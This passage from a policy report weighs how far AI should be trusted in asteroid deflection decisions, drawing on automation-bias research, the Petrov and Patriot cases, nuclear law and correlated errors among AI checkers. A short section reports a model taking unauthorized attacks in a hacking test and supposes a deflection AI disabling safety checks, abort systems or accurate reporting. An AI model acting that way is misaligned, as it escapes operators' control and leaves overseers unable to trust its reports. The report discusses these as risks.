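Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the screen. Yet they did better overall, with about 89 correct responses against 84 for students without it. The aid was right 88% of the time, so the students added almost nothing as a check on its mistakes.

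Skitka then tested remedies on 144 more students. Adding a second crew member made no difference, and neither did an instruction to verify everything or the word "verify" on the screen. Teaching students about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they still missed as many unannounced events.

Much of the newer evidence comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from 2026, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had in fact invented the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists,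 the figures were 82% and 46%.

Wrong advice also does damage in studies with real language models. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) found that suggestions from language models helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases but didn't help specialists. Biased answers removed much of the benefit.

People also reject good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 doctors. Those who could consult a language model had a median score of 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those who couldn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a newer trial by Everett and colleagues, in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors working with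 the AI weren't clearly better than the AI alone.

A simple formula shows when a reviewer helps. Let e be the AI's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and f the share of its good recommendations that the reviewer wrongly rejects. Then:

error rate after review = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × f

The students in Skitka's study rejected about 35% of the wrong instructions. If an AI is wrong one time in 100 and reviewers catch 35% of its errors, review leads to more wrong decisions overall once they reject more than about one good recommendation in 280. As the AI improves, it becomes harder for a reviewer to improve on its decisions. This calculation treats accepting a wrong recommendation and rejecting a good one as equally bad, which they may not be, and it leaves out the value that people place on having a say.

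Automation bias is not universal, however. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Many of the nine tested paid online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Among experts doing a task from their own jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent. In a hospital trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no sign in doctors' notes that they were copying the AI's assessments.

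Planetary defense specialists would probably also do better than students, at least on orbits and spacecraft. But even they have no experience of deciding on a real deflection. Exercises would help, though an AI that recognises an exercise may not make the mistakes it would make in a real emergency.

Officials and their own analysts could write down a recommendation before they see the AI's. The long warning time makes this practical, because if the two disagreed, they would have months to find out why. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research showing that people rely less on bad advice if they must decide before they see it. It adds that explanations can increase over-reliance, but that they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone.

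### Petrov and the Patriot batteries

Scharre's *Army of None* opens with the best-known case of a person overruling a machine. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite system Oko reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. Tensions were high because the Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, on duty in a bunker near Moscow, was responsible for reporting any launch to his superiors. Oko then reported four more missiles, with the highest level of confidence.

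Petrov doubted the warning because the system was new and a real surprise attack would surely have involved far more than five missiles. He called the ground radar operators, who would also have seen real missiles coming over the horizon, and they had detected nothing. He still thought the odds of a real attack were about even, but he reported a malfunction. He was right, because the satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

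During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews made the opposite mistake. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes how, on 22 March, a Patriot battery's software classified a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The software defined such missiles very broadly, and the Tornado's path fit the definition. The aircraft's identification system had failed without the aircrew knowing, so it didn't answer the battery's electronic query.

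The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. The army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They fired at the aircraft and killed both men on board. According to the British inquiry, if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

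Commanders then put the launchers on standby so that they could check again before anything fired. Hawley explains that this failed because the batteries stayed in automatic mode, in which the system fires unless a person stops it. When radar interference produced a false missile track, the officer in charge ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only to prepare, but in automatic mode a ready launcher fires at once. The Patriot missile searched for a target, found a US Navy F-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

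The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the 30 days of fighting, and only nine Iraqi missiles that Patriot engaged. Patriot units shot down two of the coalition flights, or about one in 20,000. But those two made up 18% of Patriot's 11 engagements, because real threats were so rare. Asteroid warnings have the same problem, since nearly every asteroid that might hit Earth will miss.

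Some of these failures began long before the war. Tests had already shown that the software could misclassify aircraft, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that operators' training never included this information. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) also traces the accidents to how the military bought and developed the software.

Petrov had only minutes, so time alone doesn't explain the difference. He knew what a real attack should look like, and he could ask people whose radars didn't depend on the satellites. The crew that fired on the Tornado had a symbol on a screen, a poor radio link and training that discouraged doubt. Still, Petrov's case is weak evidence that people generally overrule machines well. He was close to guessing, and his decision would be infamous if the missiles had been real.

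Officials facing an asteroid would have Petrov's advantages as long as the independent centres and analysts keep operating. They might also trust the system too readily, as the Patriot crews did. Petrov distrusted a new system, but an AI that had given good advice for ten years would be much harder to doubt.

### When oversight becomes an excuse

A veto that doesn't work can be worse than none if it persuades people to accept a bad system. Green (2022) makes this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which surveys 41 such policies. Green finds that people mostly can't do the checking these policies expect of them. The policies then make flawed algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift blame to the human overseers. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, to show evidence that any human oversight works,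 and to win public approval before they start.

Human oversight sometimes works. Green cites a case in which staff caught an algorithm's errors, and the studies of experts doing their own jobs also suggest that oversight can work. Moreover, Green's evidence comes largely from routine government decisions, where a busy official may have minutes for each case. A panel with six months to study one asteroid might do much better. These are reasonable objections to Green, but neither shows that a veto over an asteroid mission would work, so Green's demand for evidence still applies.

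Green's argument most weakens the idea that a veto would at least make an AI's decision legitimate. If governments accept a mission because a minister could have stopped it, but the minister had no means of judging it, they have in effect accepted the AI's decision.

European law takes a more hopeful view of oversight. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to:

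- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse that output;
- stop the system so that it halts "in a safe state".

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This is stricter than the setup in Skitka's experiment, where putting a second student at the same screen didn't help.

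None of this is binding yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, in force since 27 July, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Even then, Article 14 probably won't cover an AI adviser on asteroids, because planetary defense is not among the Act's high-risk uses.

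The AI Act would still be a useful checklist, but it has two weaknesses. First, awareness of automation bias only partly protected Skitka's students, and *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the law focuses on developers and neglects the design and working conditions that cause the bias. Second, there may be no safe way to halt a deflection.

### Veto or consent

A veto lets the AI's plan go ahead unless someone stops it, while a consent rule requires someone to approve the plan first. The difference matters when people fail to decide, as governments facing an asteroid well might.

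Suppose an AI recommends a launch, and a panel of governments has a 30% chance of failing to agree by the deadline. When the panel does decide, it is right 90% of the time.

| | Launch unless vetoed | Launch only with consent |
|---|---|---|
| A needed mission doesn't launch | 7% | 37% |
| A harmful mission launches | 37% | 7% |

Letting the AI launch unless a human vetoes it guards better against deadlock than requiring human consent, but worse against a reckless launch. If nine in ten of the AI's launch recommendations are right, consent is the better rule only if a harmful launch is more than nine times as bad as a missed one. The case for consent weakens as time runs out, because missing an early launch date may do little damage, but missing the last one could lead to the destruction of a city.

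Both rules depend on the panel's independence. If the panel approved every recommendation it managed to vote on, a harmful mission would always launch under a veto rule. Under a consent rule it would launch 70% of the time, and only deadlock would stop it in the remaining cases.

After the F-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because there is often too little time to get approval before a ballistic missile lands. Luckily, no more missiles came. Asking for approval before an asteroid mission would be much more practical, but the F-18 case shows that the approval must be unambiguous. Approving preparations for a launch shouldn't count as authorising the strike.

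Neither a human veto nor a requirement for human approval helps if the AI wrongly recommends waiting, because there is no launch to veto or approve. The students in Skitka's study made this kind of error when they missed events that the aid hadn't announced. Governments could guard against this error by requiring a named official to sign a decision each time they let a launch date pass. The decision would have to include reasons from analysts who hadn't yet seen the AI's advice.

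## Could the power to deflect asteroids be misused?

Yes, someone could sabotage a deflection that the world needed, or change the goal of the system in charge of it. Putting an AI in charge would create new ways to do both. Either would be easier than turning an asteroid into a weapon, which is the misuse people usually fear but probably the least practical kind.

### The case against standing ready

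The best-known version of the fear comes from two American astronomers, Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro. Sagan and Ostro (1994), in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*, argue in four steps:

1. Any method that can push an asteroid off a collision course can also push a harmless asteroid onto one.
2. Impacts large enough to threaten civilisation are very rare. The odds of one in the next century are about 1 in 5,000.
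3. Somebody is more likely to misuse a deflection system in that time than to need it.
4. Astronomers would probably see a dangerous asteroid decades ahead, so humanity loses almost nothing by waiting until they find one before building a system.

If all four are right, a system that stands ready in advance adds more danger than it removes.

Sagan and Ostro accepted that making an asteroid hit Earth is harder than making one miss, but not hundreds of times harder. Astronomers then knew of about 100 asteroids a kilometre or more across, and only about one a century would come close enough for anyone to redirect it into Earth. But about 2,000 probably existed. Once a survey meant to protect Earth had catalogued nearly all of them, an attacker might need only a few years to identify a suitable one from the catalogue.

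The odds in the second step are based on the assumption that a global catastrophe happens about once every 500,000 years. If each one killed 1.5 billion people, the average would be 3,000 deaths a year, compared with about three million a year from smoking at the time.

The argument depends mostly on the third step, for which Sagan and Ostro had no figure. They called the annual probability of misuse "unknown but probably much higher" than that of a natural impact. As evidence, they cited Hitler and Stalin, who showed that people willing to destroy on a huge scale can come to power. They also worried about careless technicians, so their argument covers accidents as well as malice.

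A simple comparison shows how unlikely misuse would have to be. A standing system adds risk if:

chance of misuse > chance of a natural impact × share of impacts the system would prevent

At the 1994 odds, a deflection system that stops 90% of impacts would do more good than harm if its chance of misuse were below about 1 in 5,600 per century. But astronomers have since found about 95% of the asteroids between 1 and 10 km across. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that one of that size will hit in the next century at 1 in 120,000, which lowers the break-even point to about 1 in 133,000. A 1 in 50,000 chance of misuse would have seemed acceptable in 1994 but seems too high now. Ord considers a self-inflicted impact extremely unlikely, but thinks it may still be a bigger risk than a natural one.

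The argument is much weaker for the smaller asteroids that planetary defense now mostly deals with. A 50-metre asteroid hits about once every 1,000 years, a roughly 10% chance per century, and would probably land in the sea or somewhere thinly populated. An attacker who managed to divert one would cause an explosion that nuclear-armed states can already produce.

Long-period comets are also an exception to the fourth step, because they fall in from far beyond the planets and might give only a few months' warning. Sagan and Ostro acknowledged this, but thought a defense against them would cost more than civilisation could afford and bring even less acceptable risks.

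If agencies built nothing until a real threat appeared, they would also have to attempt their first deflection without practice. DART's engineers found the heater problem only because they could fly the spacecraft for months before it had to work. Agencies could practise on harmless asteroids without keeping a fleet ready to launch, but they would still be developing the technology before astronomers had found a threat, which is what Sagan and Ostro mainly objected to.

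After the Cold War, nuclear weapons laboratories were looking for new work. In *An Uneasy Alliance Over Defending the Earth* (2009), Morrison describes how the physicist Edward Teller called for developing and testing asteroid defenses, including nuclear ones. Teller and Carl Sagan had been bitter opponents over nuclear policy, and Teller refused to meet Sagan even though both wanted a survey of dangerous asteroids. Sagan saw no solution except to leave deflection to a later generation that might handle it more responsibly.

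### Why an asteroid makes a poor weapon

Christian Ruhl answers the argument in *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, written for Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises donors. Ruhl's best point is that an asteroid would be a slow weapon. Analysts at RAND, an American research institute, estimated in 2002 that one would take months at best to arrive after someone decided to use it. The intended victims could use that time to push it away, and the dispute that led to the attack might be over before it hit.

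An attacker would also have trouble aiming, since hitting a small target is harder than making an asteroid miss Earth. Allowing for the pull of Earth's gravity, an asteroid sent through a random point within the Moon's distance of Earth would have about a 1 in 1,900 chance of hitting the planet. Hitting a chosen country would be much harder. The DART mission supports this argument, since predictions of how far its impact would shift Dimorphos's orbit varied about fourfold.

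Large asteroids rarely pass close enough to Earth to be used as weapons, but suitable small ones are more common. The RAND analysts thought an attacker could find one within a month or two.

Ruhl also argues that anyone able to redirect an asteroid could get a simpler weapon of mass destruction for less. A government with nuclear missiles would gain little from an asteroid, and the impact of a large asteroid might ruin the attacker's own climate. Armies also usually want to capture or destroy something specific. Ruhl considers this last argument the weakest, because the Soviet Union developed biological weapons of doubtful military use and some terrorist groups have wanted to kill almost everyone. Even so, Kendal and colleagues, citing Morrison, conclude that practical constraints have mostly discredited the idea of redirecting an asteroid at an enemy.

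An attempt at misuse might go unnoticed. Sagan and Ostro doubted that countries would share all their data or pay for the necessary monitoring. In Nautilus' *Should We Really Be Messing with Asteroid Orbits?*, the astrobiologist Caleb Scharf adds that surveys concentrate on finding new asteroids rather than checking whether the roughly 30,000 already in the catalogue have changed course. This gap would probably be cheap to close, because survey telescopes already photograph many known asteroids while looking for new ones, and software could flag any that had left its predicted path.

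AI could make it much cheaper to design a mission, which would weaken some of these replies but not others.

| Reply | Effect of cheaper mission design |
|---|---|
| Suitable asteroids are few | Somewhat weaker: software can search a catalogue faster, but can't add asteroids to it |
| Aiming is hard | Weaker: planning and steering get easier, though the strength of the push stays uncertain |
| Redirection is slow | Unchanged: the asteroid's orbit sets the pace |
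| Other countries would see it | Possibly stronger: AI could also help watch for changed orbits |
| Easier weapons exist | Unchanged, or stronger if AI makes those weapons cheaper too |

The two most important replies, that an asteroid would be a slow weapon and that easier ones exist, therefore still hold. But more organisations may become able to reach an asteroid. Soldini and colleagues want small autonomous spacecraft that engineers could prepare in under five years, and mining companies might want to move asteroids closer to Earth. Scharf expects asteroid mining to make both accidents and deliberate misuse easier. Ruhl thinks the danger could also grow if people settle elsewhere in the Solar System, because an attacker on Mars would not suffer from an impact on Earth.

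One response is to develop only methods that would be useless to an attacker. According to a summary on the EA Forum, a discussion site about doing good effectively, Ord suggests that research on large asteroids might be limited to methods that can't change an orbit accurately. He gives nuclear explosions as an example, because they could knock an asteroid off course but are too imprecise to aim it at a particular country.

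Limiting the accuracy of deflection technology wouldn't stop someone who didn't care where the asteroid landed, or someone who used a nuclear deflection device directly as a weapon. It would also make legitimate missions more dangerous, since planners need accuracy to avoid moving the danger to another country and to keep the asteroid out of keyholes, small regions of space that would put it on course to hit Earth later.

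### What the law says about nuclear devices

According to an article in SpaceNews, a kinetic impactor would generally be enough unless the asteroid was more than 300 metres across or astronomers found it very late. Asteroids of that size hit about once every 100,000 years. The article questions keeping nuclear devices ready for that long, when an accident or deliberate misuse might be the greater risk. This is a good objection to a special stockpile for asteroids, but it is less persuasive against adapting an existing weapon once a threat appears, because governments' arsenals already carry these risks.

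Scientific American's *NASA's Flimsy Argument for Nuclear Weapons* says that nobody will need nuclear weapons against dangers from space. That seems too confident for asteroids that are very large or discovered late.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibits nuclear explosions in outer space. The year before, the United States had exploded a 1.4-megaton device 400 km above Earth, which damaged satellites and disrupted communications and power. The treaty's plain wording would prohibit a nuclear explosion to deflect an asteroid, but China and France never joined it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans stationing nuclear weapons in space.

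SMPAG's legal experts concluded that a nuclear device would count as a nuclear weapon even if it were built for planetary defense. Keeping one in orbit would therefore be illegal. Launching one from the ground straight to an asteroid might not count as stationing it in space, but exploding it would still break the test ban as written.

Kendal and colleagues describe several ways around this:

- Lawyers could read the test ban in the light of its purpose, which was to keep radioactive material out of the human environment. An explosion in deep space might then fall outside it. Kendal and colleagues admit that this may not persuade everyone.
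- Governments could treat the explosion as peaceful, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows. They would then have to convince other countries that the project wasn't a disguised weapons programme.
- The UN Security Council could approve a single exception, using criteria agreed in advance.
- Engineers might design a device that could explode only against an asteroid, and governments could then argue that it wasn't a weapon.

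Security Council approval would have the firmest legal basis, but a single veto could block it. The special device would do the most to prevent misuse, if engineers could build one and prove to suspicious governments that it worked as promised. Kendal and colleagues offer the device only as a thought experiment. They also warn, following Morrison, that simply suspending the treaties or pleading necessity could damage global security.

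*Nuclear Devices for Planetary Defense* (2020) argues that a nuclear device would have to work reliably after possibly many years in space, so complete tests should take place well before anyone needs it. It also raises the question of whether governments should change the law to permit such tests. Tests would reduce the risk in a decision that allows only one attempt, but they would also give nuclear powers a legal reason to set off explosions in space, and other countries might never be sure what the tests were for. Johnson asks whether an emergency would leave time to reassure the other nuclear powers before a launch.

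### Who may set off the device

An AI with full authority over such a mission would have authority over a nuclear explosive. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden of the United States and Xi Jinping of China affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They were surely thinking of war, but if SMPAG's lawyers are right that a nuclear device used against an asteroid is a nuclear weapon, the same principle should apply to it.

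The statement was a political commitment, with no inspections and no definition of human control. The following month, the annual US defense act made it policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a nonbinding resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command systems.

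The missing definition matters for asteroids because no person could time the explosion. A spacecraft approaching at 10 km/s covers 10 metres in a thousandth of a second, so software has to trigger the device. Human control would have to mean that people authorise the detonation beforehand and can cancel it while a signal can still arrive in time. Software that carried out an authorised detonation would have a role like that of DART's guidance system, whereas an AI that decided whether to authorise it would be making a decision that Biden and Xi said a person should make.

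### Hijacking and false data

Ruhl describes two ways a terrorist group or hostile state might hijack a deflection system. The attackers could take over a practice mission and try to steer a harmless asteroid into Earth, or they could disable a mission on its way to stop a real threat.

A practice mission is a less worrying target than a real one because an attacker would have to redirect a safe asteroid toward Earth, and a spacecraft built to nudge it may not be able to do that. DART, for example, could not have put Dimorphos on course for Earth. If an attacker disabled a real mission, the asteroid would hit unless someone stopped it. A group could threaten to do this to make demands, or might simply want the impact to happen. The opportunity exists only in the very rare periods when a dangerous asteroid is on its way.

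Ruhl therefore suggests that donors could wait for an actual deflection project before paying to secure it. Waiting may be reasonable for an ordinary spacecraft, which engineers would build for that mission, but it is riskier for an AI system, because somebody could tamper with a model during training, years before astronomers found the asteroid.

An attacker could also feed the system false information without tampering with the system itself. Forged telescope observations would probably not fool anyone for long, because observers around the world measure the same asteroid and several centres calculate its orbit. But checking is harder when an asteroid has faded from view, as 2024 YR4 did in 2025. Forged measurements from a reconnaissance spacecraft would also be hard to check if no other spacecraft had visited the asteroid, and a false mass could lead planners to send an impactor that was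 too light.

Governments might also hide true information. Johnson finds no treaty that explicitly requires a country to warn another about an asteroid. In the nearest precedent, the International Court of Justice ruled in 1949 that a country should have warned ships about a minefield in its waters, but Johnson is unsure whether that ruling extends to natural objects in space. It could therefore arguably be legal for a government to instruct its AI to say nothing. Amateur astronomers would probably spread the news anyway if they could see the asteroid.

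A government may reject even accurate data if it distrusts the source. Many people who saw the Chelyabinsk explosion in 2013 at first took it for a nuclear strike. Johnson warns that a country hit without warning might make the same mistake, especially if it couldn't confirm the natural cause itself and didn't believe foreign experts. An AI could identify the explosion as an asteroid within minutes, but that would calm the damaged country only if it trusted the AI, and a finding from a rival's AI might make it more suspicious.

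### A changed goal

An authorised operator could misuse the system without breaking into it. In the earlier hypothetical with countries A and B, suppose an operator changed the goal from minimising total deaths to minimising deaths in A. The AI would then recommend speeding the asteroid up instead of slowing it down, which would put B in danger.

A reviewer who checked the orbit, spacecraft and casualty calculations behind the new recommendation would find them all correct, because the only change was in whose deaths counted. This is probably the most plausible kind of misuse, since it requires no secret mission and might not look like wrongdoing. The American benchmarks already count only American losses, and a government could describe the change as ordinary policy.

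The standard replies to Sagan and Ostro don't help much here, because the asteroid is already on its way, the mission is public, and other countries may even have helped pay for it.

### An AI that exceeds its instructions

The AI itself could also misuse this power, even without an attacker. In AISI's hacking challenge, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized action against people outside the test. In a simulated replay, it sometimes attacked even after researchers had told it not to.

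That challenge did not involve spacecraft, but an AI in a deflection system could exceed its instructions without any goal of harming people. If people told an agent to keep a mission on schedule, it might treat a slow safety check as an obstacle and switch it off. It might also switch off a system that let operators abort the strike.

The slowness of asteroids is the best protection against their use as weapons, because it gives people time to see what is happening and respond. It offers less protection against an AI that interferes with monitoring, since even ten years of warning is little help if the people in charge are relying on reports that are no longer accurate.

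### National tests and mistrust

China is planning its own kinetic impactor test, which Soldini and colleagues expect in 2028, possibly on the asteroid 2015 XF261. The test would resemble DART, and there is no obvious reason to consider it more threatening. A country with its own impactor would also depend less on American help in an emergency.

Other governments may still be suspicious. According to Kendal and colleagues, the rockets and payloads for a kinetic impactor resemble weapons that destroy satellites, and a laser that can vaporise an asteroid's surface can also damage a satellite. They also cite a report that China's state agency for defense technology advertised for planetary defense experts during the alarm over 2024 YR4. The agency's involvement doesn't show hostile intent, since space programmes in many countries have military links, but it makes it harder for outsiders to tell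 a defensive project from a weapons project.

Countries could reduce the suspicion by publishing an asteroid's planned path before each test, as Ruhl suggests. Astronomers anywhere could then check the result. Soldini and colleagues propose working with the UN's space office to create a Panel on Asteroid Orbit Alteration to help govern future deflections.

Sharing the technology itself is more difficult. The Aerospace Corporation (2021) notes a concern that foreign states could misuse what the United States shared with them. But keeping it secret gives those states more reason to fear it. Sagan and Ostro saw no easy solution in 1994, and considered it "wildly unrealistic" either to spread the technology among many countries so they could restrain one another or to reserve it for the United Nations.

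An AI would make a national deflection programme harder for outsiders to judge. Foreign astronomers can measure where an asteroid went after a test, but not what goal the AI was pursuing or what it would do with a different asteroid. China or the United States could publish its system's instructions, but a rival would also need evidence that the system followed them, which even the developers of a general-purpose model can't yet provide.

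## Who or what should hold each part of the decision?

Software should steer the spacecraft on its own, and it could start warnings and early planning unless people object. People, advised by AI, should choose the deflection method and authorise the launch. This division depends on whether anyone can undo each step, how well engineers can test a machine at it, how much time there is, and how far the step involves values.

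The table gives the highest level of machine autonomy that seems sensible for each part of the decision on present evidence. These levels are this report's own judgment, not any agency's policy. At level 1 a machine calculates, at level 2 it recommends, at level 3 its decision stands unless a person vetoes it, and at level 4 it acts alone.

| Step | Can anyone undo it? | Can engineers test a machine at it? | Time to decide | Value judgements | Highest sensible level |
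|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | Mostly | Yes, on real asteroids | Days, sometimes hours | Few, once thresholds exist | 3, or 4 if impact is hours away |
| Plan | Yes, apart from lost time | Yes, in exercises | Weeks | Few | 3 |
| Send reconnaissance | Yes, apart from the money | Partly | Months | Some | 2, or 3 if the spacecraft already exists |
| Choose a method | Until time runs short | Partly | Months | Many | 2 |
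| Launch | While the spacecraft can still turn away | Not the whole decision | Weeks to years | Many | 2 |
| Steer | Until shortly before impact | Yes | Seconds | None | 4 |
| Strike or abort | No | Partly | Minutes | Some, which people can settle before launch | 4, within limits that people set |

Warnings can go to level 3 because the thresholds are already numerical and astronomers check the calculations against real asteroids every day. The main benefit would be that a government could no longer keep a threat quiet by doing nothing, since somebody would have to block the warning on the record. The change would save little time, because people took only two days to issue the warning about 2024 YR4. Astronomers should still be free to issue a warning themselves, in case the program misses something.

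Planning could also start by default whenever an asteroid crosses the threshold. Under that rule, SMPAG's members could still have chosen to wait on 2024 YR4, but they would have had to stop work that had already begun. The public might also find planning less alarming if it were routine.

Byers and colleagues think the decision on whether to send a reconnaissance mission will always be yes if there is time. The choice is then between a quick flyby and a slower mission that stays alongside the asteroid and can measure its mass. That choice would suit a high delegation level, except that someone has to provide several hundred million dollars. Reconnaissance can also fail, perhaps too late to send a second spacecraft, so Byers and colleagues want backups. A spacecraft that worked but measured the mass incorrectly might be worse, because every later calculation would use its figure.

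Choosing a method involves far more disagreement about values. An AI can show governments the risks of each route and device under several goals, but people should choose between the goals.

Final steering is much easier to delegate because the goal is fixed before the software takes over, engineers can test the parts, and people are too far away to help. DART showed that this can work with conventional guidance software, but its success doesn't support giving a general-purpose model control of the thrusters.

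The decision to launch is the hardest part to assign because nobody can rehearse all of it, countries may disagree about whose safety matters, and refusing to launch becomes as irreversible as striking the asteroid once the last launch date has passed.

### Launching without committing to a strike

A launch is less final if operators can still call off the strike. In the earlier invented example, waiting was always better if an early mission had a 7.5% chance of turning a miss into a hit.

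Now suppose that while the spacecraft is on its way, astronomers learn whether the asteroid will hit, and operators can turn the spacecraft aside if the asteroid is going to miss. Launching early then becomes the better choice if an impact would do more than about $10.7 billion of damage. If the command to turn aside fails one time in 20, the threshold rises only to $11.2 billion. The ability to abort in flight can therefore matter more than a better estimate of the risk.

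People would have to decide early to call off an impact. A spacecraft with DART's speed and thrusters, aimed at the centre of an asteroid the size of Dimorphos, would need to start turning about six and a half minutes before impact to miss. If the asteroid were as far from Earth as the Sun is, signals would take more than eight minutes each way. Even if people decided instantly, they would have to rely on a picture taken at least 23 minutes before impact, when the asteroid was about four pixels wide. The spacecraft's own software could wait until the asteroid was about 13 pixels wide.

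People should therefore decide whether the mission still makes sense days or weeks before the spacecraft arrives. Software can handle last-minute faults under rules people set before launch, such as turning the spacecraft away if it can't distinguish the target from a second object. Those rules should depend on what happens after an abort. A doubtful strike isn't worth the risk if another spacecraft can follow, but it may be if this is the last chance to save a city.

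Stopping a slow push partway can be worse than continuing it. It is sensible to stop only where the asteroid would hit a stretch of the risk corridor where an impact would do little harm, such as open ocean. An AI that switched off an ion beam as a precaution could leave the asteroid on course for a city. A slow push also takes long enough for governments to change, and a new government might want to stop at a point that suits only its own country.

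### Separate control of launch and payload

Nobody should be able to both launch and detonate a nuclear device alone. One organisation could control the rocket and the flight while another held the code that arms the device. The Aerospace Corporation (2018) suggests a similar arrangement for joint missions, with strict separation between the components each state supplies. States could contribute money or logistics where sharing technology would be risky.

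Requiring two key holders to approve a strike protects against a reckless one but makes a necessary one easier to block. Suppose each key holder wrongly approves a harmful strike 5% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both approve it only 0.25% of the time. But if each wrongly blocks a necessary strike 5% of the time, at least one of them does so in almost 10% of cases. If both rely on the same AI's report, their mistakes are linked, and the chance that both approve a harmful strike could rise from 0.25% towards 5%.

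Someone must also decide what the device does if it loses contact and never receives the code. It should probably stay unarmed, because an unauthorised nuclear explosion is so dangerous, but then a radio fault could let an asteroid destroy a city.

Dividing control may not reassure other countries either. Byers and colleagues note that putting a nuclear device on a reconnaissance spacecraft is a separate decision from using it, but they expect opponents to treat the two as much the same. A kinetic impactor has no separate payload to lock, because the spacecraft itself does the damage. The nearest equivalent to a lock is a second authorisation before the final approach.

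### Can several AIs check one another?

Several AIs can catch one another's careless mistakes, but they are much worse at catching mistakes they share. Engineers first met this problem with ordinary software. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the computer uses the majority result. The method works best if the programs fail independently.

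In the classic test, published in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 programs that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They told the students not to discuss the work with one another, then ran every program on the same million cases.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the programs failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two cases. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, and rounding made the answers wrong in borderline cases.

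Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and the two researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their original claim was fairly modest, since they had tested one application and said the result didn't mean the method never works.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. The 48 programs that passed an initial screening failed together on 429 cases, compared with 115 expected. Many agents made the same geometrical mistake, calculating the circle that passes through three points when they needed the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared in programs from different companies' agents and in different programming languages.

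Voting still helped, cutting the average number of failures per million cases from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority of three. But the worst groups of three failed 419 times, because a vote can't correct a mistake that most of the voters make. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern on 224 programming problems. Combining five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half the gain there would have been if the programs had failed independently.

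Recommending a launch is more like judging a claim than writing a program, and shared errors are common there too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. A standard formula converts the average correlation between their errors, r, into a number of independent votes:

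independent votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × r)

The correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar judges would never raise that above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% if they had been independent. The sentences they judged are ambiguous enough that people often disagree about them too, so the exact figures may not apply to orbits or spacecraft.

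Even in mathematics, where answers are clearer, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that all 67 models in a comparison failed on the same 17 of 330 problems, so no vote among them could have produced a correct answer to any of those 17.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models accept the same false claim. For two models that are each wrong a fraction p of the time, with correlation r between their errors:

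chance that both are wrong = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

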